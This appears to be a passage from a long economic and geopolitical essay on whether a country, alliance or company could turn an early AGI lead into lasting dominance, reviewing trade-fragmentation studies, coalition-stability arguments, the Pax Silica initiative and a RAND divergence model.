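Forethought has roughly this deal in mind when it suggests that a country with more than half of world output could accept only the trades that preserve its ability to outgrow the rest. The deal is hard to design, because a favourable price doesn't stop the buyer from learning from the product. The others would also do better to refuse it if they expected the leader to back down. A government that cares about its citizens' income would lose 20 by carrying out the threat, so the threat is more believable from one that cares about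 dominance.

### Estimates of the cost of decoupling

*Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism*, a review for the IMF by Aiyar, Chen and colleagues (2023), covers estimates of what it would cost to split today's world economy. The losses range from 0.2% of world output for limited fragmentation to 7% for a severe split, according to The Standard's *IMF warns of fragmentation risk*, and some countries could lose 8 to 12% if technology decoupled as well. The IMF (2023) put the 7% at about $7.4 trillion, the combined size of the French and German economies.

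Actual losses are still near the bottom of that range. The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) estimates that fragmentation already costs $213 to $307 billion a year, or about 0.2% of world output.

*The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2022) has the most relevant model for outgrowing the rest of the world, because it includes the spread of knowledge through trade. In the model, companies learn from the inputs they buy, so a country becomes more productive by importing from more productive countries. Góes and Bekkers chose the strength of this effect to match countries' growth between 2004 and 2019.

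The study sorted ten regions into a Western and an Eastern bloc, based on how their governments vote at the United Nations, and simulated raising the cost of trade between the blocs until trade between them fell by 98%. The table shows the resulting losses of real income by 2040.

| Scenario | Loss of real income |
|---|---|
| Full decoupling, Western regions | 1–8%, median 4% |
| Full decoupling, Eastern regions | 8–12%, median 10.5% |
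| Decoupling in electronics only | 0.4–1.9% |

In Góes and Bekkers's model, the Eastern bloc loses more than the Western bloc when trade between them falls, because its companies have less chance to learn from more advanced Western ones. India, part of the Eastern bloc in the model, loses only 1 to 2% of its income directly from reduced trade, but 7 to 10% from slower learning. Western productivity hardly changes, since Western companies learn mostly from one another. When Góes and Bekkers moved Latin America from the Western to the Eastern bloc, its losses became two to two and a half times as large.

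These results support part of Davidson's case, since they suggest that a rich bloc could cut off a poorer one and go on innovating. But the effect on relative size is small. If a Western bloc with 60% of world output lost 4% and the rest lost 10.5%, the Western share would rise only to about 62%. The model probably overstates even this shift, because it assumes that followers learn only through trade, when in practice they also read papers, hire foreign engineers and steal designs. However, the model describes today's economy, where growth doesn't accelerate with size. With AGI, a small early gain in share could have much larger effects later.

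The model also forces every country to take a side. *Trade Ties That Bind*, by Bolhuis, Ilyina and colleagues, instead lets 185 economies choose between an American bloc, a Chinese bloc and neutrality. The two blocs don't trade with each other, and neutral countries face 20% higher barriers when they export to either. Even so, almost 90% of countries, with over 60% of world GDP, prefer to stay neutral because they trade heavily with both sides. The European Union's choice matters most, because other countries tend to follow it if it joins a bloc.

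The same model includes a contest in which the United States and China care about their relative position. In one outcome the United States loses 1.1% of GDP and China 1.7%, and in another the United States loses 1.0% and China 0.4%. Both countries are always poorer than they would be without trade barriers, but either can lose less than the other. Bolhuis and colleagues conclude that a world split into two blocs wouldn't be stable.

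Neutrality doesn't protect countries from the costs of fragmentation. The World Economic Forum estimates that it could reduce GDP growth by 10.7% in countries outside the main blocs, compared with 6.4% worldwide. Some neutral countries gain for a while by trading with both sides. Schulze and Xin (2025), in *Demystifying Trade Patterns In A Fragmenting World*, studied six such countries and found good evidence of a benefit only for Vietnam, which began to make more of the goods it sells to the United States. They expect all countries to lose in the long run. Neutral countries also make it harder for a bloc to outgrow its rivals, because restricted goods can reach those rivals through them, as smuggled chips do through Southeast Asia.

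### Why allies trade more freely

The trade models measure income, but governments also worry about what a trading partner will do with its gains. Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) describes two ways trade creates power. A country can use imports to build up its own strength, for example by stockpiling war materials. It can also gain influence over a partner that can't easily replace the trade. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany, which bought so much from the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe that they came to depend on it.

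Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield applied similar reasoning to alliances in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993). Trade makes a country more efficient, which frees workers and money for its military. This extra strength benefits both countries if they are allies, but it is a danger if they are rivals, and the companies doing the trading ignore that danger. Gowa and Mansfield therefore expected freer trade between allies than between rivals, and they found it in data covering 80 years from 1905. The effect was stronger when two great powers dominated the world, as in the Cold War, than when there were several. With only two camps, an ally was less likely to switch sides, so there was less risk that its gains would strengthen an enemy.

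The Cold War fits this account. According to the IMF's *Cold War II?* (2023), trade between the opposing blocs fell from 10–15% of world trade to under 5%, then rose to almost a quarter in the decade after the Cold War ended. A similar split would hurt more today, because trade now equals about 60% of world GDP, compared with 24% during the Cold War. Neutral countries are also a larger part of the world economy than they were then.

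Security therefore gives a bloc's members a reason to trade freely with each other and restrict trade with outsiders, but only while they expect to stay allies.

### Whether a majority would keep splitting

Davidson objects that even a bloc with a secure majority could later split. If 100 people each controlled an equal share of the world economy, any 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But once those 49 no longer mattered, 26 of the 51 could outgrow the other 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join in the first place.

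Suppose that any group with more than half of a bloc's remaining members can permanently expel the rest, that nobody can make binding promises, and that every member cares most about not being expelled. We can then work out which blocs would be safe by starting with the smallest and working up.

- One person is safe. Two are also safe, because neither has more than half.
- Three are unsafe, because two of them can discard the third and then be safe themselves.
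- Four are safe. It would take three to discard the fourth, and one of those three would then be discarded in turn. Whoever expects to be that person refuses.
- Five, six and seven are unsafe, because four of them form a majority that will hold together.
- Eight are safe, because four is only half of eight, and every larger faction would shrink to four.

The stable sizes double each time, giving 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. A far-sighted group of 100 would therefore form a bloc of 64. If 51 people discarded the other 49, 32 of the 51 would then discard the remaining 19.

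This depends on how people feel about risk. A member of the bloc of 51 who doesn't know who will be discarded has a 32 in 51 chance of getting 1/32 of the world economy. On average that is worth 1/51 of the economy, which is more than the certain 1/64 that the larger bloc offers. People willing to take risks might therefore join the smaller bloc, and Davidson lists risk-taking as one reason the objection could fail. He compares it with coups, which people attempt even though doing so sets a precedent for their own overthrow.

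Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed a more general version in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), where members of a ruling group have unequal power and can eliminate one another. If two members are even slightly unequal, the stronger can eliminate the weaker, so a pair is no longer stable. With nearly equal members, the stable group sizes become 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63.

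Unequal power can also make the strongest member a target. Suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could discard the third, but the stronger of the two could then discard the weaker, so all three stay together. If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins, the original three have 12 of the total 22 and can discard it safely, because they would still stay together afterward. A leading country with less than half of the world economy could be in the same position as the fourth member.

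The same reasoning applies to an American-led alliance. Suppose that the United States has 25% of world output, the European Union 18% and other allies, acting together, 12%. No member has more than half of the alliance's 55%, and in any pair the larger partner could later discard the smaller, so the three have a reason to stay together. This would change if an AI boom took the United States above 30% while the others' shares stayed the same, because it would then have more than half of the alliance's output and could outgrow its allies without their help.

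The United States would still need its allies against everyone else. China and the other outsiders would together produce almost 40% of world output, more than the United States' share of just over 30% if it left the alliance. An outside rival therefore helps to hold the bloc together, and the allies lose this protection as the bloc outgrows the rival. CoCom, the Western export-control committee, similarly closed within a few years of the Soviet Union's collapse.

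### Ideology, promises and state power

Davidson offers three more replies to the objection. One is that a bloc might unite around an ideology such as democracy, and its members could reasonably expect that no smaller group would later unite around an equally strong cause that excluded them. Shared ideology has a mixed record of holding allies together. China and the Soviet Union were both communist, but they fought on their border in 1969. NATO has outlasted the Soviet Union by 35 years.

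Democracies also put their own companies first. Leicht writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that Anthropic included no foreign companies or governments when it first released its Mythos model to selected users in 2026, and that the US government objected when Anthropic wanted to expand access. Allies are far from abandoning one another, but a two-month delay like the one Leicht describes would matter a great deal if economies doubled every month.

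Another reply is that AI could help countries make promises they can't break. They might, for example, hand the enforcement of a treaty to AI systems that none of them can change. Every government would then have to verify what those systems do and be sure that nobody could secretly retrain or replace them, which no one yet knows how to do.

Countries in a bloc can already make a breakup economically damaging by spreading essential production among themselves, as the chip industry happens to be spread. This protection lasts only until one member can make everything itself, which AGI would allow sooner. Legal promises can also be bypassed. The European Union's treaties contain no procedure for expelling a member, but they let members leave, so a majority could leave together and found a new union without the rest.

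Davidson's last reply is that the leader might be a single country, whose government could stop half of its economy from breaking away. This is his most convincing reply, because governments have police, courts and armies to prevent such a split. But the reply doesn't apply to an alliance, and today only an alliance could reach half of world output. Even in a single country, a small group that controlled the government could exclude everyone else from the gains.

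### Current coalitions

The main coalition around AI supply chains is Pax Silica, which the United States launched with six other countries in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) reports that by August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on access to AI. The European Commission joined on behalf of the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

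On paper, this is a majority of world output at market exchange rates, since Japan, Britain and India add about 3% each to the American and European shares. At purchasing-power parity, even all the advanced economies together would need India's roughly 8% to come close to half. India's alignment is therefore important, but it is uncertain. Góes and Bekkers placed India in the Eastern bloc because of its votes at the United Nations, but India has since signed agreements with the United States.

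In November 2026 ten countries signed another agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration covers know-how, components and materials as well as ports, energy systems and digital platforms, and the American government proposed five working groups to implement it.

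The signatories agreed to treat the security of these technologies as a shared responsibility. But they adopted no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, as *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, points out. Guancha also reports that some EU members fear Washington's broad rules could limit their freedom to regulate technology. The Chinese government objects to what it calls closed and exclusive circles. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of trying to blockade the AI supply chain.

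None of this amounts to a trading bloc that could outgrow its rivals. The members don't trade freely with one another and still do a lot of business with China. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, supports the initiative but notes that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean finds few tangible results by summer 2026 and warns that the effort will fail if partners don't see clear benefits. A real bloc would have to give its members a reason to turn down Chinese trade and some assurance that the United States wouldn't later leave them behind.

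### Options for countries without frontier AI

Most countries will never develop the most advanced AI themselves. Leicht argues that they should secure access to American models by offering something the developers need, such as sites, electricity and funding for American data centres. Leicht thinks the United States would find it hard to break such a deal because it would lose computing power it had already paid for.

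That protection may not last. Chips go out of date within a few years, and the American developer would still control the models and future chip deliveries. If growth were very fast, the United States might soon have so much computing power at home that it could do without a foreign data centre.

Countries could also hold on to products and skills that others can't replace. Leicht mentions ASML's lithography machines, South Korean memory and Taiwanese chips, as well as manufacturing skills in Germany, Italy and Japan and drug production in India. These give a country leverage while the leader is still building up its industry, although the leader has a strong incentive to use AI to replace what these countries supply.

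Leicht advises countries against trying to become self-sufficient in AI. A country that keeps out the best foreign models makes its other companies less productive and ends up with a second-rate AI industry that the AI leaders don't want to buy from. This is sound advice for a small country on its own, but Leicht does not consider what could happen if many such countries combined their factories, materials and markets, which together are far larger than those of the United States.

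Pax Silica makes that kind of cooperation less likely. Bean describes it as a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which each partner signs its own agreements with the United States and supplies what it is best at. Each country may get better access to AI this way than by waiting for the others to organise. But if they all make separate deals and don't build up trade with one another, the bloc with three quarters of world output never forms, and the United States only has to stay ahead of each country individually.

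## A model of when a temporary lead becomes lasting

A lead lasts if its own effects widen it faster than rivals can narrow it by copying the leader. Sytsma's RAND model combines both forces in one set of equations for a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. It assumes that AGI can do all human work, including physical work. Its hardware consists of chips, data centres and their power supply, and it doesn't include robots separately.

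### The four gaps

The model tracks up to four gaps between the two economies. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

- The technology gap, x, compares how much each unit of labour produces, whether the labour is human or AI.
- The deployment gap, z, compares how much labour each economy has per person, counting its working AI systems as labour.
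- The hardware gap, h, compares the physical capacity to run AI.
- The capital gap, k, compares all other machines and buildings per person.

Together they determine the gap in income per person, y:

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z),

where 0.3 is capital's usual share of income. If investment responds immediately, k rises to match x + z, and the income gap becomes simply x + z. A leader with twice the technology and twice the deployment then has four times the income. If investment responds slowly, 70% of that logarithmic gap appears at once and the rest follows as capital builds up.

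Because Sytsma's model uses logarithms, leads can grow much faster in it than they first appear to. If one economy steadily grows a few percentage points faster than another, the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes rises in a straight line. In Sytsma's model, the logarithm can grow exponentially, and each time it doubles, the ratio is squared, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold.

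### The three equations

When hardware is plentiful, the technology, deployment and hardware gaps change at these yearly rates:

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start. They last for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade away.

Each λ describes how the size of a gap affects the gap's own growth. A negative λ means that copying, market saturation or the follower's own investment closes the gap. At −0.14, the logarithmic gap halves in about five years. Sytsma always makes λz and λh negative, but λx can be positive. A positive λx means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI further, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

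The other coefficients measure how one gap affects another. Using AI widely produces data and experience that improve it (β), better AI gets more use (ρ), and a richer economy can spend more on hardware (μ).

If the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, hardware limits deployment. Another term, −τ(z − h), then slows deployment, and h replaces z in the technology equation because a country learns only from the AI it can run.

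### Two ways to diverge without an intelligence explosion

Suppose that the head start is over, hardware is plentiful, and both λx and λz are negative. A deployment gap of z can sustain a technology gap of βz/|λx|, the point where learning and copying balance. A technology gap of x can in turn sustain a deployment gap of ρx/|λz|. One trip round this loop multiplies the original deployment gap by βρ/(λxλz), so the gaps widen if

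βρ > λxλz.

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel.

When hardware is scarce, h takes the place of z, and with fast investment the income gap is x + h. The hardware equation becomes

dh/dt = μx + (λh + μ)h.

By the same reasoning, a hardware gap sustains a technology gap of βh/|λx|, which sustains a hardware gap of μx/|λh + μ|. The gaps now widen if

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

The reinvestment rate μ appears on both sides because hardware also raises income, which pays for more hardware. Stronger reinvestment therefore speeds up the loop and slows the natural decay of the hardware gap. Sytsma calls the result a hardware moat. A chip shortage holds the leader back but can hold the follower back more, because the leader has more money to spend on new capacity. Slow investment delays divergence in both cases but doesn't prevent it.

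Sytsma illustrates the model with four archetypes. One, an intelligence explosion with λx at 0.1, diverges whether or not hardware is scarce. The table applies the two conditions to the other three.

| Archetype | Plentiful hardware: βρ and λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ and λx(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 and 0.0625, converges | 0.0005 and 0.06, converges |
| Stable gap | 0.08 and 0.0225, diverges | 0.01 and 0.015, converges |
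| Development flywheel | 0.81 and 0.04, diverges | 0.09 and 0.02, diverges |

The "stable gap" is stable only while hardware is scarce. Even then, the logarithmic gap would eventually halve only about every 32 years, so a twofold lead would take about that long to shrink to 1.4-fold. With plentiful hardware, the logarithmic gap would eventually double about every five years.

The flywheel case diverges easily because its assumed learning effect is very large. With β at 0.9, learning alone would improve a leader's technology by 87% a year relative to the follower's if the leader had twice the follower's deployment.

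### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn coefficients, 500 times for each combination of head start and investment speed. The main measure is how often the leader's income per person reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that ratio, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income. A leader starting from parity would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio within 20 years.

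| Length of head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Between 20% and 24% of runs converge in every scenario. A longer head start doesn't change this, because neither condition for divergence depends on the head start. It only enlarges the gap that the feedback acts on.

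The remaining runs meet a condition for divergence but don't reach a 100-fold income gap by year 20. Their gap at that point averages only 1.3-fold. A six-month head start in the middle of Sytsma's range would produce a gap of about 1.6-fold before any feedback, so these runs could look much like convergence for 20 years.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx, which Sytsma counts as an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it through the hardware moat and only two through the flywheel, which usually ran into a hardware shortage first. In a shorter account of the model, Sytsma gives a median time of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion, though some runs took only three, and 14.5 years without one. The 96% may exaggerate the role of AI progress because it includes every run with a positive λx, even if reinvestment produced much of the gap.

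### Intervening after a fivefold gap

Sytsma also tested policies that the follower adopts once the leader's income is five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and its ability to build more. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each policy prevents the 100-fold gap.

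| Policy and strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When medium denial fails, it delays the 100-fold gap by an average of 0.9 years with an explosion and 4.9 years without one.

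The policy does poorly against explosions largely because of how Sytsma defined it. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04, but in explosion runs λx can be anywhere up to 0.5. The cut makes λx negative in only about 8% of positive draws, and in the rest the technology gap keeps widening by itself. A policy that halved the speed of the leader's AI research would presumably do much better. The results without an explosion come from just over 80 runs.

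Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the explosion cases, where strong denial succeeds about a quarter of the time if it starts early. It fits the other cases less well, because strong denial works about equally well there over a range of early starting points, and tripling the policy's strength at a fivefold gap raises its success rate from 30% to 93%.

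The simulations also assume that the follower has these powers, without explaining how it gets them. A country with a fifth of the leader's income per person could impose full-stack denial only if it controlled something the leader needed. The leader in the model also never retaliates or finds a substitute.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma draws each coefficient uniformly from a range, which for λx is −0.30 to 0.50. λx is therefore positive in five-eighths of draws, or about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. All of those runs diverge, and about 78% of them reach a 100-fold gap. Only about 5% of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx reach a gap that large.

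The headline result therefore depends mostly on the assumed probability of self-reinforcing AI progress, which the model can't estimate. Someone who accepted the model's other assumptions but put that probability at one in five would expect a 100-fold gap in about 20% of cases, compared with 51% across all the simulations.

The upper limit for λx has a further problem. Sytsma derived it from research by Forethought on whether AI could rapidly speed up its own software development. Software progress is currently equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months, a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year. If automation made this four times as fast, it would add 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's advantage survives copying, which gives an upper limit of about 0.5.

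But 0.5 is the speed at which a gap would open, whatever its size, so it belongs with φ, the constant part of the technology equation. Using it for λx would mean that the leader gains almost nothing from a small gap and gains faster and faster from a large one. With 0.5 as a permanent constant and λx at −0.15, the technology gap would level off at 0.5/0.15, or about 3.3, which is still an enormous lead of 28-fold.

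Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses an equation of this kind to study a possible pause in AI development. If the leader advances at a constant speed ν, the follower's own research advances at a, and copying closes a share δ of the gap each month, the gap settles at

(ν − a)/δ.

This is a lasting lead of fixed size, like the one in Krugman's model. It can't be the final outcome under Sytsma's equations, because once the head start has faded, the gap must eventually either disappear or grow without limit.

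Gan also assumes much faster copying than Sytsma. In Gan's main example, δ is 10.6% a month, which would halve the gap in six and a half months. The fastest copying in Sytsma's range would take more than two years. At Gan's rate, even the development flywheel would converge when hardware was scarce (0.09 against 0.128). Gan's figure comes from an assumed scenario and concerns AI research, which probably spreads faster than technology in general. Still, it shows that the lower end of Sytsma's range is no more secure than the upper end.

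There is even less evidence for β and ρ. Sytsma found no precedent for either and let both range from 0 to 1. The head starts can also be very large. A two-year head start with average values would produce roughly a sevenfold income gap before any feedback, which already exceeds the fivefold gap at which the follower intervenes.

### Evidence on the technology gap

So far, the gap between leading and following AI developers doesn't seem to be compounding. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023 (range: 4 to 14 months). It also found that the best open-weight models, from any country, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. But a gap in ability can grow while the lag in months stays the same, so these lags don't prove that λx is negative.

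Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that developers improve more in the categories where they lag behind their competitors, and that the top of the rankings has become more crowded. Their data come from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. This supports a negative λx, although the study is about companies and which answers people prefer, while Sytsma's model is about the productivity of whole economies.

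Whether a lead appears to last can depend on how it is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) compares a developer whose spending on computing power grows exponentially with one whose spending stays constant, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. On a test with a maximum score, the developer with constant spending always catches up eventually, because both scores approach 100%. On a measure without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the developer with growing spending can stay ahead forever. Sytsma's technology gap has no maximum, so converging test scores are weak evidence that it is closing.

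The hardware moat could still form even if models really did converge. Sytsma argues that DeepSeek's R1 narrowed the gap in ability but not the gaps in deployment or infrastructure. China is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale, so it might gain this kind of advantage without the best models. In that case, export controls aimed at keeping frontier AI from China wouldn't be enough to preserve an American lead.

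### Catch-up that strengthens with the gap

A follower that is far behind has more to copy, but it may also be less able to use what it copies. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares two equations for how copying affects the follower's growth. Let R be the leader's level of technology divided by the follower's, and c the strength of copying. In the equation Nelson and Phelps proposed in 1966, copying adds c(R − 1) to the follower's growth rate, which grows without limit as R rises. In the logistic diffusion equation, copying adds c(1 − 1/R), which can never exceed c. Sytsma's equation uses c·ln R, which lies between the two.

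The table shows what copying adds to the follower's yearly growth rate when c is 0.15.

| Leader's technology relative to the follower's | Logistic | Sytsma | Nelson and Phelps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 2 times | 7.5% | 10% | 15% |
| 5 times | 12% | 24% | 60% |
| 100 times | 15% | 69% | 1,485% |

The three equations are almost identical for small gaps but lead to very different outcomes. Suppose we ignore deployment and the leader's AI progress reinforces itself at a rate of 0.4. In Sytsma's version, λx is 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, and the logarithmic gap doubles every 2.8 years indefinitely. With Nelson and Phelps's equation, the gap stops growing when the leader's technology is about 5.6 times as good as the follower's. With logistic diffusion, the gap grows even faster than in Sytsma's version.

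Sytsma acknowledges that stronger catch-up would turn unlimited divergence into a very large but finite gap. In this example the gap isn't very large, but it stays that way only if copying doubles the follower's level of technology every year. That seems a lot to expect of a country that also has to build the factories to use what it copies.

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two equations on the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the logistic one fitted better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per adult in 1960 to catch up with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below the threshold, which had risen to 1.95 years.

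On this evidence, permanent divergence threatened the least educated countries, not industrial powers such as China or Germany. AGI could change what a country needs in order to catch up. If the new requirement were a large supply of chips and electricity, many well-educated countries might fail to meet it.

### Human workers, trade and technology transfer

The main model treats AI and human labour as perfect substitutes. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this with a formula for how much extra AI labour adds to an economy's total effective labour. If q is the amount of AI labour per human worker, a 1% increase in q raises effective labour by s%, where

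s = q^ε / (1 + q^ε) and ε = (σ − 1)/σ.

σ measures how easily AI can replace people. With ten units of AI labour per worker, 10% more AI labour raises effective labour by about 9% if AI and human labour are perfect substitutes, and by 7.6% if σ is 2. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution at first weakens the feedback through deployment, but that this effect disappears as AI takes over more of the work.

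This is true only if σ is above 1. If σ were 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer for substitution between tasks, the same 10% increase would raise effective labour by less than 0.05%, and adding more AI would make the effect smaller still. As a rough guide, the flywheel condition becomes sβρ > λxλz, and the "stable gap" archetype converges even with plentiful hardware once s falls below 0.28. Permanent weak links could therefore stop the flywheel, but they wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion in this model, which assumes that better technology makes human workers more productive too.

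The model has no trade in goods or services. It uses λx and λz to represent every way that technology spreads, and keeps both constant however far apart the two economies grow. Sytsma notes that both sides might gain if the leader exported AI-intensive products, and that the follower might then have less reason to develop its own.

The model therefore doesn't cover the disagreement between Davidson and Kokotajlo over AI services sold abroad. In the model's terms, a follower that rented the leader's AI would narrow the deployment gap, but the leader could spend the rent on hardware and learn from how its AI is used abroad.

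The model has only two blocs, so it also leaves out neutral countries that trade with both sides and followers that pool their factories and markets. And it measures income, which a country would still have to turn into power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, argues that even sole possession of AGI wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would first have to find uses for it that were worth the cost.

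## Whether a company or a small country could do it

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so its output would have to double only 1.6 times to match what everyone else produces today. A company or a small country starts with a much smaller share, so it would have to grow far faster or stay ahead far longer.

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument took little account of starting size. He estimated that a 30-year lead could have been enough to take over the world in the industrial era. He based this estimate on large countries but applied it to AI projects too. One critic replied that a project with a billion dollars a year is only about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would need about seventeen doublings to match the world. A lead just long enough for a great power to make its last three doublings would leave the project more than ten thousand times too small. Kokotajlo accepted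 that the necessary lead depends on starting size.

| Actor | Share of the world economy | Doublings needed to match everyone else | Time if it doubles every month | Time if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 1.6 | 7 weeks | 19 months |
| Israel | about 0.5% | 7.6 | 8 months | 7.6 years |
| Company with $1 trillion of capital | 0.25% | 8.6 | 9 months | 8.6 years |
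| Project with $1 billion a year | 0.001% | 17 | 17 months | 17 years |

In the table, the company's share is of world capital, and the other shares are of world output. The table assumes that nobody else grows in the meantime.

### A trillion dollars and nine months

In an appendix to the Forethought essay, Davidson describes how a company might do it. The company would first gain a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. This would give it control of nearly all the world's cognitive labour. It would still need factories and robots, so the argument also depends on automating physical work.

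The company has to own more productive capital than the rest of the world before a competitor gets equally good AI. It can't buy that much, since even $1 trillion a year is little compared with the world's capital of about $400 trillion, so it has to build machines that build more machines. Davidson generously assumes that it starts with $1 trillion worth of these machines and has nine months. If they double every month, it ends up with 2⁹ = 512 times as much, or $512 trillion.

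| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion | Starting capital needed to get there in nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months | $0.8 trillion |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2 years 2 months | $50 trillion |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8 years 8 months | $238 trillion |

With the one-year doubling time that Davidson expects soon after AGI, the company would finish with 0.4% of the world's capital. Monthly doubling would require the company to build $256 trillion worth of machines in the ninth month alone, roughly what the whole world now invests in eight years.

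The machines could start more slowly, with a doubling time of 2.4 months, if their growth rate rose with the cube root of their number.

Davidson originally counted the nine months from when the company developed AGI, and he thought the scenario unlikely because he doubted that machines could double every month so early. He also reasoned that competitors with AGI and more factories would learn more from running them, so they would soon have better machines as well as more of them. He later decided that this second argument holds only after AI software has stopped improving quickly. Until then, a competitor that has just reached AGI still has much weaker AI than the leader, and the leader may learn more from each robot it builds.

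He therefore moved the start of the race to the end of the intelligence explosion. This makes the scenario more plausible because the company doesn't need monthly doubling until then, when its AI is far more capable and has had longer to experiment with robots. The company can also improve its designs over several generations of machines, while the rest of the world, which starts with much more capital, would build the same number of machines in a single generation.

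In the scenario Davidson now finds most plausible, a company has a six-month lead and about $250 billion of physical capital, with a doubling time that starts at one month and keeps getting shorter. If the doubling time stayed at one month, the company would have only $16 trillion of capital by the end of its lead. He would still bet against the company, though with less confidence than before.

### What AI companies can spend

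A trillion dollars is no longer an unusual sum for the industry as a whole. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to make capital investments of $720 to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce of more than $1.5 trillion for nine American and Chinese cloud companies in 2027. But these companies compete with one another, and even Amazon, which plans to spend the most, would need four and a half years to spend $1 trillion at its 2026 rate. Much of the money also goes into data centres, which can't build more data centres by themselves.

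The leading AI developers have much less money. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). By the end of October its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). But in the year from the end of September it has to pay $70.7 billion under purchase and lease agreements, mostly for computing, which leaves little for robots (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

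OpenAI's quarterly revenue reached $10 billion for the first time, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal half of today's world output in just under seven years. But growth has already slowed, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports none over the previous two months.

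The two companies have combined revenue equal to about 0.1% of world output. This overstates their share, because GDP counts only the value a company adds to what it buys. Neither has a monopoly. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts, which are a sign of strong competition.

A company could instead raise the trillion dollars from investors. Anthropic hopes for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it lists on the stock market. To raise $1 trillion at that valuation, it would have to give new shareholders about 42% of the company.

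### A small country six months ahead

Kokotajlo argued in 2025 that even a small country could outgrow everyone else if it were months ahead in a very fast intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it. His example was Israel, which he first imagined with 5% of the world's AI computing power. He conceded that the United States, with more than ten times as much, would catch up quickly. He then assumed that Israel had superintelligent AI and the United States was six months from getting it, a setup he called unlikely.

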